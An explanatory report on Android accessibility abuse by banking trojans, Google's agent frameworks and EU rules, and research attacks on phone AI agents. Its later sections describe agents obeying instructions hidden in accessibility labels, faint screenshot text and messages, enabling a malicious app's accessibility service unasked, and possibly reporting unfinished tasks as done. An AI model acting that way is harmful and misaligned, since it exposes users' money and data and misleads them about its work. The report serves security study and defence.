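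After pairing, the trojan can run commands with the authority of the developer's command line, which can do more than an ordinary app. Google left this command line largely open when it restricted other routes, so the trojan should in principle be able to turn on special permissions, lift restricted settings and install unregistered apps without the 24-hour wait.

RatHat uses the connection to keep a tunnel open to the criminals' server and to restore the malicious app after the owner uninstalls it, so turning off the accessibility service may not be enough to stop it. For ToxicPanda, IntelFusions repeats advice from the antivirus company Malwarebytes to turn off developer options altogether before uninstalling anything.

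RatHat also records the positions of the victim's touches directly from the touchscreen's driver and compares them with known keypad layouts to work out the PIN. Hiding the keypad from accessibility services doesn't prevent this, because RatHat doesn't need to read the keys. Shuffling the digits probably would prevent it, but would annoy people who enter their PIN from habit.

Intrusion Logging, a newer Google tool in Advanced Protection, can help investigators after an infection if the phone's owner had already turned it on. Zimperium used its records to expose RatHat's activity, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*.

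### AI in the trojan and in its making

A script like Gustuff's can fail when a bank moves a button or the phone uses another language. RatHat gives the accessibility tree to a live AI model, which decides where to tap or scroll. The tree suits this because it already describes the screen as text. The model can look for a menu item by its meaning, so the criminals don't have to prepare for every phone maker's version of Settings.

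The sequence of taps also varies from one phone to the next. Arntz points out that this makes the trojan harder to detect with tools that look for fixed patterns, which could be a problem for some of Google's behaviour monitoring. But the trojan has to stay in contact with the model, each decision takes time, and a wrong tap might alert the victim. It is unknown whether RatHat steals more than a well-written script would.

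RemControl's developer used AI at an earlier stage, to build the trojan's supporting tools. Group-IB's *RemControl* (2026) attributes the trojan's fake bank pages to AI, and Group-IB believes an AI assistant also wrote much of the software on the criminals' server. The developer, apparently a Russian speaker, had probably told the assistant that the project was a parental monitoring app. Documentation the developer left exposed calls the theft of login details "quiz completion".

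Since July 2026, RemControl has targeted more than 30 banks in six countries across Western Europe, the Middle East and Canada. A trojan needs a convincing fake page for each bank, in the right language, and criminals used to rent Anubis or Cerberus partly to avoid making these pages themselves. If an AI assistant can produce them quickly, a small group can attack many banks without renting a trojan. The rest of RemControl's attack is conventional, and the trojan requests accessibility access immediately after installation.

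### A copy of the bank's app in a work profile

Gigabud, a trojan active since 2022, hides the theft from the bank's malware detection. Group-IB found that its operators install a second app, Vwork, which they adapted from the open-source tool Shelter. Shelter lets people run a second copy of an app in a work profile, and Vwork does the same on command from Gigabud.

1. Gigabud gets accessibility access in the personal profile and steals the victim's bank login and the phone's PIN. The bank's app may detect the trojan, but no money has moved yet, so the bank may do nothing.
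2. Vwork creates a work profile and copies the bank's app into it. In one case that Group-IB confirmed, the copy was a tampered version of an Indonesian bank's app.
3. The criminal makes the transfer from the copy while a black screen hides what is happening.

Android keeps the two profiles apart, so the copy may not detect the malware in the personal profile. To the bank, the transfer appears to come from a new, uninfected device. Gigabud's operators give up the main advantage of on-device fraud, apparently because avoiding the malware alert matters more to them. A bank that makes customers register new devices could still stop the theft, unless registration relies on a code sent to the infected phone.

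Group-IB observed about 1,469 compromised devices in Indonesia between February and July 2026 and estimates the losses there at around $961,000, or about $650 a device. It describes these figures as indicative. The trick also creates a new warning sign, because a work profile is rare on a phone that no employer manages, unless the owner set it up. Group-IB recommends its own product, which can block a transfer when two or more such signs occur together.

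### Banking apps that refuse to run

Many banking apps now check which accessibility services are active. If they find one they don't recognise, they warn the customer or refuse to work. Singapore's major retail banks added measures against malware to their apps in September 2023, and Hong Kong's followed in February 2024. Standard Chartered's *Google Pixel Devices*, a guide for customers in Hong Kong, tells them to open the accessibility settings and turn off access for potentially risky apps.

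The figures from Hong Kong come closest to a measured effect. According to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft*, banks there had more than 30 cases of malware manipulating banking apps in 2023. In October 2024 the regulator wrote that banks had reported no new cases since the measure began. The numbers are small and come from the banks, and some criminals may have moved to other countries, but a fall from more than 30 cases to none is hard to explain by chance. The problem persisted in Singapore, where the police issued their *Police Advisory On Malware-Enabled Scams On Android Devices Targeting Senior Citizens* in June 2026.

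The malware FjordPhantom, which the security company Promon discovered, can defeat the check for accessibility services. *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (Minn, Phan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. FjordPhantom runs the bank's app, unaltered, inside another app that the criminals control. If they instead removed the check from a copy of the bank's app, the app would usually detect the change.

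The sandbox doesn't protect the bank's app there, because Android treats it and the malicious app as one app. When the bank's app checks for active accessibility services, FjordPhantom intercepts the check to hide the malicious service. The victim must still install the fake app and turn on that service.

Minn and colleagues tested 83 banking and finance apps from seven countries and territories in East and Southeast Asia. They first ran each app normally for 30 seconds, then inside a fake app modelled on FjordPhantom. They counted apps that crashed the second time as protected and the 36 that kept running as vulnerable.

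| Country | Share of tested apps that kept running |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 75% |
| Indonesia | 58% |
| Thailand | 57% |
| Japan | 15% |
| South Korea | 13% |

Singapore's share is six apps out of eight, so testing a few more apps could easily change the ranking. (The paper's list of apps adds up to 90, but its percentages fit only if the researchers tested 19 Indonesian apps and eight Korean ones, for a total of 83.) Minn and colleagues also write that 225 million people are exposed, but this figure is the sum of the vulnerable apps' downloads, and many people have more than one banking app.

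The test shows that an attacker could manipulate these apps, but it doesn't show that the attacker could steal money through them. Another of the paper's figures can't be right, because it counts 46 vulnerable apps among those with protection against virtual environments but only 36 in total. Six of the eight apps that used a commercial "protector" product passed. Some of the researchers work for Promon, which sells protection against FjordPhantom.

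### Customers who need an accessibility service

Group-IB advises banks to block transactions whenever an app they don't recognise has accessibility access. A bank will recognise TalkBack, but perhaps not a less common screen reader or a program that lets someone operate the phone with a single switch. A customer who needs one of these to use the phone would have to turn it off or do without the bank's app. Xu and colleagues make the same objection to apps that withhold information when they find an untrusted service, because legitimate services lose that information too. Nobody seems to have counted how many disabled customers are locked out by blocking transactions this way.

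Xu and colleagues suggest using Android 14's property to protect only the sensitive parts of a screen. A lesser-known screen reader would then keep working if its developer has declared it as an accessibility tool.

Coinbase's method of asking customers to shake the phone doesn't require the company to recognise every legitimate service either, but some people with limited movement can't do it.

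## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that operate the whole screen

Banking apps that won't run alongside an unfamiliar accessibility service can also shut out customers who want an AI system to use the phone for them. Such systems, called GUI (graphical user interface) agents, carry out tasks by viewing an app's screen and tapping and typing in it, so even a legitimate agent needs much of the access that banking trojans try to get. Google barred agents distributed through its store from using accessibility services and built a narrower interface for them, which at first only its own assistant could use. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open that interface to competitors.

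### Why an agent needs what a screen reader has

Google's developer guide *Android Computer Control* gives the example of a user asking an assistant to order a small tea for pickup at their favourite cafe. An ordinary chatbot app runs in its own sandbox, so it can explain how to place the order but can't see or operate the cafe's app. A GUI agent can. It captures the screen, an AI model chooses an action such as tapping "Menu", and the agent performs it. The agent then captures the screen again to see what has changed, and repeats these steps until the tea is in the basket or it gets stuck.

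A screen reader needs the same access, but its user chooses each button, while an agent's user makes one request and lets the model choose perhaps thirty taps.

Huang and colleagues found that assistive apps differ from malware mainly in what triggers an action and where the data goes. Agents blur both differences, because a person starts the task but doesn't trigger each tap, and the agent may send screenshots to a company's servers, where a larger model can analyse them. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour could easily mistake this for on-device fraud.

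App developers can let agents act without using the screen. With AppFunctions, an Android interface, a developer offers actions, such as creating a note, that agents on the phone can call directly. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* also describes a route through the developer's own server, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside services. Both let the developer decide what agents can do, but the developer has to build the integration first. An agent that operates the screen works with existing apps without changes to them. In *android intelligent os core modules*, an analysis of Android's source code, utzcoz (2026) calls this approach "universal UI automation".

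### The first routes to the screen

By 2020 an accessibility service offered everything an agent needs, so any developer could use one to build an agent. The user had to give the agent full control of every app, including their banking app, and it kept that control until they turned the service off.

Google also used this approach in a demonstration in May 2025. Project Astra, its experimental AI assistant, found a document online, scrolled through it to find a piece of information and then searched YouTube for related videos. According to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), the prototype captured the screen through Android's screen-recording interface and sent taps through the accessibility interface. Google played parts of the demonstration video at double speed. An agent this slow is a nuisance because the owner can't use the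 phone while it works, and an incoming call or an alarm can cover the button it is about to press.

An agent can also operate the phone through a debugging connection, which lets a connected computer capture the screen and send taps without an accessibility service. This suits researchers testing an agent better than ordinary customers, who would have to leave on a developer tool that trojans such as RatHat also exploit.

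ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, avoided both routes with its Doubao phone assistant in December 2025. The assistant had system-level access on a ZTE phone, so the owner didn't have to turn on an accessibility service. Some apps blocked it. Their developers may have had a security reason, since software-generated taps are also a sign of on-device fraud, and a commercial one, since advertisements have little effect on an agent. Android's security model calls for the agreement of the user, the phone maker and the app's developer. Doubao had the agreement of the first two, but not of every developer whose app it operated.

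### Google Play's ban on autonomous agents

Since January 28, 2026, Google Play has prohibited apps from using the accessibility interface to start, plan and carry out actions on their own. Google announced the ban in October 2025 and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. Under Google's guidance, apps may automate actions through the interface only for a narrow purpose that the user clearly understands.

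Google still allows fixed scripts, such as a user-written rule that opens a parking app whenever the phone connects to the car. An app breaks Google's policy if the user says "find me a space near the office" and a model works out which buttons to press. Verified accessibility tools are exempt only if the autonomous function serves the app's core purpose of helping people with disabilities.

Google's *Preview*, a summary of policy changes, gives the reasons. Autonomous behaviour can change a user's settings without permission and get around Android's privacy controls. It can also use the interface deceptively by taking actions the user doesn't know about or hasn't agreed to.

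Banking trojans have done all of this, but mostly with fixed scripts like Gustuff's that did no planning, so the distinction between scripts and planning doesn't separate harmless apps from harmful ones. A better argument for the distinction is that a reviewer can read a script and compare it with the app's stated purpose, but nobody can list in advance what a model will do in an app it has never seen.

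The ban applies even when users know exactly what they have asked an agent to do. Google accepts disclosure and user consent for other non-assistive apps, but not for agents, however clear the explanation. This is hard to reconcile with Google's third reason, which concerns actions taken without the user's knowledge or consent.

The ban could also hurt the people who would benefit most from agents. Someone who can barely tap a screen might need an agent to order groceries. But a general assistant doesn't count as an accessibility tool, so the agent would have to come from a developer who builds mainly for disabled people.

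In its policy, Google tells developers to use a narrower interface than accessibility wherever one will do. Android has two such interfaces for agents, AppFunctions and Computer Control, but the European Commission found that Google reserved both for its own services. A competing assistant on Google Play could therefore use neither accessibility nor the narrower interfaces, while Google's own assistant, Gemini, didn't need accessibility.

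The rule applies only to apps on Google Play, so it doesn't affect criminals who distribute a trojan like RatHat elsewhere. An honest developer could also offer an agent on a website, but restricted settings would block its accessibility service until the user lifted the block in the hidden menu.

### Computer Control, step by step

Computer Control is an Android framework that lets a preinstalled AI assistant operate chosen apps on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. Android Authority found it in a test version of Android 16 in October 2025. The framework builds on a system service from Android 13 that let people run a phone app in a window on a Chromebook. The steps below are based on Google's description, with some details from Android Authority.

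1. **Permission to ask.** The assistant must hold a privileged permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. Only an app that carries a signature on a list in the operating system can hold it, so in practice Google or the phone's maker must have approved the app. The user has no switch that would give the permission to anyone else.
2. **The session.** The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, which it will use one after another. The phone allows only one active session at a time.
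3. **The dialog.** Android itself asks the user whether the assistant may automate these apps.
4. **The work.** If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on the virtual display. The assistant opens an app, captures what it shows, and sends taps, swipes and text.
5. **Handing back.** The assistant can give control to the user, for instance to confirm a payment, and the user can also take over without being asked.

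The virtual display solves the main problem with the Astra demonstration. The owner can read a message while the assistant orders tea, and a phone call doesn't hide the cafe's menu from the assistant.

When the owner wants to watch or take over, Android shows a copy of the virtual display and passes the owner's taps back to the original. The copy can be a different size from the original. If Android put the original in a resizable window instead, resizing the window could make the app restart in the middle of the order.

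The framework can also prevent the assistant from opening or touching apps outside the session, a limit that accessibility services never had. An assistant with permission to use only the cafe's app can't open the bank's. Within a chosen app, the assistant can reach whatever the user could, because the app runs with the data already on the phone and usually with the user logged in. Access to six apps may still be broad if one of them is the email app that receives password resets for the user's other accounts.

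The developers of the six apps don't have to do anything to take part, and Android doesn't require their consent. Google says an assistant may limit which apps it automates, which leaves the decision to the assistant's maker. A cafe chain that doesn't want agents in its app would have to detect and block them itself, as some apps did with Doubao.

### "Screen automation" under special app access

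Users see Computer Control under the name "Screen automation". In a test version of Android 16, 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* found it as a new entry under Special app access. The only app listed was the Google app, which contains Gemini. It had three choices:

- Always allow
- Ask every time (the default)
- Don't allow

The description warns that the app can see and interact with other apps' screens, even when those apps are in the background. This is about as frank as the warning for accessibility services, but users now have a third option besides on and off, "Ask every time", which lets them grant permission for a single task.

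Choosing "Always allow" gives up much of this. It is unclear whether that choice also covers apps the assistant has never used. The developers' guide describes a dialog the first time the assistant uses an app, but Settings shows one choice for the whole Google app.

Android also has to handle the case where the owner opens the app the assistant is using. The test version includes text for a warning that stopping the task may lose the progress so far, and for a button labeled "Stop task & open app".

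### Where Gemini stops and asks

The rest of the user's experience depends on Gemini rather than Android. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* gives the example of booking a ride to the airport. Gemini first checks whether it can book through a direct connection to the ride company's service, and uses the screen only if it can't. It may ask for missing details and show a plan for the user to approve. It then works in the background, even if the user closes the chat, and the user can view its progress or stop the task from a notification.

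Gemini hands control to the user for some steps, such as entering a password or card details, signing in, creating an account or finalising a transaction. It is supposed to ask the user before taking other steps itself, such as sending a message to the driver or changing a delivery address. Google tells users to take control and enter passwords and card details in the app, not in the chat.

These safeguards are weaker than the limits on a session. Android enforces the list of six apps whatever the model does, but the pause before a purchase only happens if the model identifies the next tap as a purchase. Google acknowledges that Gemini might order something without permission or report an unfinished task as done, and it holds users responsible for the results. According to the same page, an attacker could also cause an unconfirmed order through prompt injection, which means placing instructions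 where the agent will read them.

Google calls monitoring the task the most important protection, but the feature's main attraction is that it works while people do something else. Watching every tap would probably take longer than ordering the tea by hand. Many users will presumably look only when Gemini prompts them, so they would depend on it to do so at the right moments.

### What had reached users by late 2026

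As of June 2026, Gemini's screen automation was a beta feature that worked in English in some food, grocery and ride apps. It required a Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro, Pixel 10 Pro XL or Samsung Galaxy S26 series phone. Users had to be adults with a personal Google account in the United States or South Korea, and only the Galaxy S26 phones worked in South Korea. Google also limited the number of requests per day.

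The tools for supervising agents were less far along. At the end of August, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* that a test version had a new "Agents" page under its privacy controls. The page is meant to list agents "that can access info or take actions within apps", apparently including ones from other companies, but it was still empty. Google had also promised a record of AI activity in Android's privacy dashboard and a status indicator called Android Halo, which shows when an agent is active in the background, much like the icons for the camera and microphone. Neither had been released by then.

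The Agents page would be the third place in Settings that lists powerful apps, after Special app access and the accessibility page. An agent built on an accessibility service might belong on all three. If the Agents page leaves such agents out, it will be of limited use for finding risky apps.

Automation on locked phones has only been found in code. In October 2025, Android Authority noted that an assistant could ask for the virtual display to stay active after the phone locked, if the owner had unlocked it to start the session. In July 2026, Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported text describing trusted apps that see and operate other apps "even if the screen is locked", after the owner has confirmed a PIN to pair them with the device. Google may never release this. It would be convenient for long tasks, but owners would be less likely to notice mistakes because they wouldn't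 be looking at the screen.

### An accessibility grant and a Computer Control session

| | Accessibility service | Computer Control session |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any app that contains such a service, subject to the store's rules | A preinstalled assistant that Google or the phone maker has approved |
| How the user grants it | A switch in Settings and a warning about full control; for many sideloaded apps, a hidden menu first | A system dialog, by default for each task |
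| Which apps | In principle all of them, except for fields that developers have hidden | Up to six, which the assistant names in advance |
| How long | Until someone turns it off | One task, though "Always allow" lets the assistant start the next one without asking |
| What the user sees | Actions on the phone's own screen, unless an overlay hides them | A notification, and a live view on request |
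| How it stops | The user turns off the switch or uninstalls the app, which trojans try to prevent | The user taps "Stop task" or takes control |

Computer Control is the better design on almost every row of the table, but it is weaker on the first, which covers who can use it. Accessibility services are dangerous partly because anyone can offer one, but that openness also lets a small company build a screen reader without asking Google. Computer Control avoids the danger by admitting only a few large companies, at least one of which sells its own assistant.

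### The European Commission's decision

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for very large platforms, requires Google under Article 6(7) to give other companies free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company), around 60% of mobile users in Europe have Google Android devices, and almost only Gemini can act in other apps. On July 16, 2026, the Commission adopted a binding decision that specifies what Google must change.

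The decision covers 11 features, which concern how users call up an assistant, what it can learn about their situation, what it can do in apps and in Android itself, and how much of the phone's hardware it can use. One of them is screen automation, and the Commission names Computer Control as Android's version of it. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts 12 features. The difference is probably access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Calendar, which the April draft listed separately and the Commission now includes under another feature.

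Google must provide these features free of charge on its own phones and those of other makers, and they must work as well for competitors as for Google. Google must not add unnecessarily cumbersome settings or extra friction, or require people to make the competitor their default assistant.

That rule limits the deliberate friction that Google has relied on for special app access since 2015. Google could presumably still ask users for consent. But if Gemini needs only one consent dialog, Google would find it hard to justify a greyed-out switch and a hidden menu for ChatGPT.

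Google may, however, set conditions for five features that the Commission considers especially sensitive:

- screen automation
- actions that apps offer to assistants, for example through AppFunctions
- control of system settings
- central access to data that apps store on the phone
- suggestions based on what the user is doing

To use these, a competing assistant needs a certificate showing that it meets standards for privacy, security and integrity. It can apply to Google or an independent certifier, either of which has four weeks to decide. The conditions must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google can't add commercial conditions. Non-AI services can apply through a separate process.

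| Date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification |
| May 1, 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| August 1, 2027, at the latest | Make the features available, in Android 18 |
| August 1, 2028, at the latest | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, in Android 19 |

Under the conditions that Wolters Kluwer gives as examples, an assistant must be able to reason about what the user wants and act on it autonomously, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI. One objection in the analysis is that nobody can measure these conditions the way they can test whether a programming interface works, which leaves a lot to Google's judgment. Google also approves the independent certifiers and can suspend an assistant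 if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

This gives Google a say over its competitors. In a 2025 decision about Apple's iPhone software, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit from the same article. It also rejected the argument that other companies are untrustworthy simply because they aren't the gatekeeper. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission may regard agents as riskier than the headphones and watches at issue in Apple's case. That seems a sensible reason to treat them differently, since a faulty agent could do more harm, such as transferring someone's savings.

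### The way around certification

*Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), Google's main public response, says the decision also obliges Google to let users bypass certification and grant powers such as screen automation to any app. The Commission's summary doesn't mention this option, though it stresses that users decide which assistants get access.

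Kleidermacher and Liderman, who work on Android security at Google, call such loopholes "a gift to scammers". Past attacks support their view, since the victims of FluBot and of Taiwan's fake drama app followed the criminals' instructions despite Android's warnings. A scammer could also talk a victim through a bypass for screen automation over the phone. An attacker might even prefer screen automation, because a virtual display hides the theft without a black overlay.

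But scammers can already exploit the accessibility switch. Whether the bypass adds much danger depends on how easy it is to reach compared with that switch, and on whether it keeps the list of six apps, the notification and the stop button. Google will design the bypass, within the limits on friction. If it is harder to reach than the accessibility switch, most criminals will probably keep using the switch.

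The bypass also matters to honest developers. Without it, a volunteer who writes an agent for disabled friends would need a certificate. The conditions Wolters Kluwer lists include policies and processes for assessing an assistant's resilience, which few volunteers have.

### Google's other objections

Google's second complaint concerns the features that need no certificate, including live access to the microphone, the camera and the screen. Kleidermacher and Liderman describe this as continuous, hidden access for any unvetted app. The word "hidden" seems doubtful, because the European Commission grants this access under the same conditions for consent and awareness that apply to Google, so an indicator that appears for Gemini can also appear for a competitor. The complaint about vetting is fairer. An assistant must have a certificate to tap in a food-delivery app but not to watch the screen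 continuously, which is odd because a thief only needs to read a one-time code to use it.

Google also objects that independent certifiers could admit an app without any oversight by Google or the phone maker. This is hard to reconcile with Wolters Kluwer's account, in which Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates. Google may mean that it can't review each app before the app gets access. It wants the final say over approval, suspension and revocation because, it says, it has the data on current attacks and answers to users when something goes wrong. Both reasons are partly true, but Google also makes Gemini, so competitors are unlikely to want it to have the final say over their products.

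Standards for securing agents barely exist, which is perhaps the most practical difficulty. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that the European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI only in December 2025, and that these don't yet cover risks specific to agents. Google has to write draft conditions by February 2027, but without an agreed test, nobody can certify that an agent resists prompt injection.

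Twelve security specialists signed the post in support of consulting experts more closely. Several work for companies, such as DEKRA and Applus+, that test or certify products and might win business from a demanding process. The specialists may still be right, and people at such companies know the work better than most.

### Replies to Google

One reply, *A big win for Android interoperability* (Nibeaudeau, 2026), came from a developer whom the Commission had consulted. Nibeaudeau works on the Android app of Home Assistant, free software for controlling a home. He argues that the decision already allows Google to require consent, show privacy indicators and let users revoke access, and that the powers at issue have been on people's phones all along for Google's use. In his view, only who decides on access has changed.

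His best evidence concerns wake words. Android can listen for "Hey Google" on a low-power chip, in an isolated process that can't send audio anywhere. Google kept other apps off that chip, so Home Assistant had to listen with the phone's main processor and full access to the microphone. Battery use rose from roughly 1% to 15%, and users had to trust the app with everything the microphone picked up. Google's restriction had pushed developers towards a less safe method. Before 2026, outside developers of AI agents were in a similar position, because they had to ask users to turn on an accessibility service before their agents could operate the screen.

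Gemini requests the user's permission for screen automation, by default every time, so Nibeaudeau goes too far in saying that Google's services use these capabilities without ever asking.

Outside groups disagreed about the draft. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called it "substantive and well-targeted". ICLE, a US research centre on law and economics, argued that Google would lose something that sets Android apart, which could make it harder to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also thought the Commission had left too little room to deal with new security problems. The certificates for five features seem to partly address this concern.

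Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a blog post, claims that Google is not allowed to apply any checks to competing assistants, but the certificates show that it can for screen automation. The post also questions whether there will be demand. Apple built interfaces in the EU for browsers with their own rendering engines, and according to the post no such browser has appeared, because the EU alone is too small a market to justify the work. AI companies might likewise ignore a version of Computer Control that works only in Europe. They may have more reason to use it than browser makers did, because operating other apps would be a new ability for their assistants, while iPhone users already had working browsers. The post also predicts that new Android features will reach Europe late or never.

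### The appeal

Google confirmed on September 29, 2026 that it had appealed the EU order on AI access. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google filed the case at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, together with a challenge to a separate order on sharing search data. Google argued that both orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. It also says Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

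Under EU law, an appeal doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise. The proceedings that led to the decision can't result in a fine, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains. To fine Google, the Commission would have to open a separate investigation into whether the company had complied.

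## 2025 and 2026: attacks on AI agents that read and tap the screen

To get a certificate under the European Commission's decision, an AI assistant will have to withstand known attacks on agents. Researchers published a series of such attacks in 2025 and 2026, and no agent they tested resisted all of them.

A banking trojan has to trick the user into turning on its accessibility service. If the user has already let a legitimate AI agent read and tap in other apps, an attacker may only need to manipulate that agent. An app without any dangerous permissions, or a stranger who sends a text message, can then use the agent's access, which Android would never grant them.

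### A tap that lands in the wrong app

The screen can change while an agent's model is choosing where to tap. For example, if a phone call comes in just before the agent taps "Send", the tap may answer the call instead.

In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of accident into an attack they call action rebinding. In their example, the user asks an agent to write "Hello" in a notes app, which happens to be malicious. The times below are the average delays they measured in another task with Droidrun, an open-source agent.

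| Time | The agent | The screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Opens the notes app | A normal page with a button for a new note |
| 1.2 s | Captures the screen | The same page |
| 1.2 to 12.2 s | Waits while the model decides to tap the button | The notes app opens a shopping app, which has a "Purchase" button in the same place |
| 12.2 s | Taps that place | The shopping app receives the tap and places the order |

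Like the game in TapTrap, the notes app doesn't need special permission for this. The model's decision was right for the screen it was given, and a filter for suspicious text finds nothing because the app contains no instruction to buy anything.

The researchers tried the attack on six open-source agents and 15 tasks, such as sending a text message, taking a photo, installing an app and deleting files. It worked for at least ten tasks on every agent, and for all 15 on two of them. The average gap between looking and tapping ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Qian and colleagues found that making agents reason for longer, which some developers do as a safety measure, widens the gap and makes the attack more reliable, because the agent still doesn't look again before it taps.

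An attacker can also exploit several taps in a row. When an agent detects that it is in the wrong app, it usually returns to the notes app and tries again, which gives the attacker another tap to exploit. Restricting an agent to certain apps made such sequences easier, because the agent then took the most direct way back.

Confirmation dialogs gave some protection. When a dialog about deleting files appeared without any context, the agents refused in 59 of 60 trials. But if the malicious app had first shown a message that the phone needed to clear cached files, they confirmed in 34 of 60. (The paper's introduction gives the increase as 0% to 100%, which is true only of the agent AutoGLM. Two others confirmed in three trials out of ten.)

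When the malicious app merely opened the accessibility settings, agents often turned on its service without being told to. Their written reasoning treated this as something the app needed to work. The effort of turning on the service is meant to make people stop and think, but it didn't make the agents suspicious. The paper gives no figure for how often this happened.

The attack works only if the user installs the malicious app and asks the agent to use it, and the attacker knows where the target button is and roughly how slow the agent is. For attacks with several steps, the researchers chose target apps they knew would keep their place when the agent left and came back.

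### Text that the agent sees and the user doesn't

Many agents read the accessibility tree, as the trojan RatHat does. The tree can contain text that isn't visible on the screen, such as the label a screen reader needs for a button that shows only a picture of a bin. A blind person who heard a label telling them to open Settings and look up the phone's build number would probably conclude that something was wrong with the app.

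In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would obey such a label. They gave the agents an ordinary task, such as summarizing a shopping list, and planted the request for the build number where the agents would read it. They ran two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two openly available models. The table shows how often the agents fetched and reported the number.

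| Where the request was | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden item in the accessibility tree | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Shopping list in a notes app | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| All attacks | 82% | 54% | 75% | 15% |

Each figure for a single attack on Mobile-Use comes from only five trials, so 40% means two successes. MobileRun's totals also include an attack through a planning guide, which Mobile-Use doesn't have. That attack used a different request and worked every time. Without it, MobileRun's totals would be 80% and 49%. The choice of model matters a lot, but even the most resistant combination usually followed the web page's instructions.

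Giving MobileRun screenshots as well as the tree had mixed results, even though hidden text appears in the tree but not in the screenshots. With Gemma 4, attack success fell from 89% to 62% when MobileRun used a separate planning step, but rose from 85% to 90% when it didn't.

Agents that rely on screenshots alone can also read text that people can't see. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (July 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues showed six models text that was only 2% opaque. All six, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read it in at least 18 of 20 trials. The researchers also hid text in the corners of the screen image, which a phone's rounded display cuts off but a screenshot includes. All five open-source agents they tested could read it.

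An attacker needs the overlay permission to draw faint text over another app. Android 12's opacity rule doesn't stop this, because a nearly transparent window is well below the limit.

Most of these trials measured only whether the agent read an instruction, not whether it followed it. The researchers carried out one complete attack, on AppAgent, which runs on a computer and controls the phone through a debugging connection. Faint text made the agent wait, which gave the malicious app time to alter the next screenshot. The altered screenshot then led the agent to run a command on the computer. Four of the five agents briefly stored their screenshots where another app could change them. The fifth, MobA, avoided this by sending its screenshots straight to the computer, so this flaw at least has a simple fix.

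All five agents also typed login details into a fake WeChat page in every trial. But the malicious app used its own accessibility service to detect when WeChat opened, so in this case the attacker already had the access that a banking trojan needs.

Zhang and colleagues concluded from what is known about human vision that people would miss the faint text. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, first published in September 2026) tested this on 195 people. The researchers showed 186 of them a screenshot that contained faint misleading text and had the other nine use the app on their own phones. None of them noticed the text. After the researchers told the first group where to look, 37% still couldn't see it.

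In this study, the attacker is an app's developer, who builds misleading content into the app. The text might claim that file sharing is locked until the user taps "OK", with a decoy button beside it. For agents that read the tree, the researchers put similar claims in it. They tested five agent frameworks and three models on 546 tasks in 13 apps. When they changed only the information given to the agent, it chose the decoy first in 77.4% of tasks on average. When they built the decoy into working apps, the agent tapped it within five steps in 67.2%.

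The decoys were harmless, so these rates don't show how much damage an attacker could do. A developer can run their own code without tricking an agent into pressing a button. The trick is more useful when the tap counts as the user's consent, for example to a permission or a purchase, but the study didn't test that.

Li and colleagues found that the agent AutoDroid was easier to mislead when its model reasoned more. They ran it with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at four levels of reasoning. On tasks that the apps supported, the agent tapped the decoy 43.3% of the time at the lowest level and 79.1% at the highest. They suggest that a model that reasons longer keeps returning to the planted text and treating it as evidence.

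To counter faint text hidden in screenshots, Li and colleagues suggest blurring or shrinking the image so that the text disappears, while Zhang and colleagues suggest raising the contrast so that it either becomes visible or washes out. Blurring can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. For the accessibility tree, Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend recording which app each piece of text came from and whether the user can see it, and never letting such text change the task, but they haven't tested this. Discarding all invisible text would be simpler, but the agent would also lose the labels of picture buttons.

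### Instructions in ordinary messages and files

If an agent follows instructions in an email, an attacker doesn't need invisible text or an app on the phone. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this risk with 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. In each task, the user's request is harmless, but the agent comes across planted instructions while working on it. These may be in a message, a web page, a social media post, a stored file or calendar entry, or the reply from an outside tool. The benchmark checks what happened on the phone, for example whether an email went to the attacker's address. Another model judges the unclear cases, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92% of the 76 cases compared.

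| Model | Attack success | Tasks left out because the agent never reached the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9% | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 | 51.6% | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 22 |
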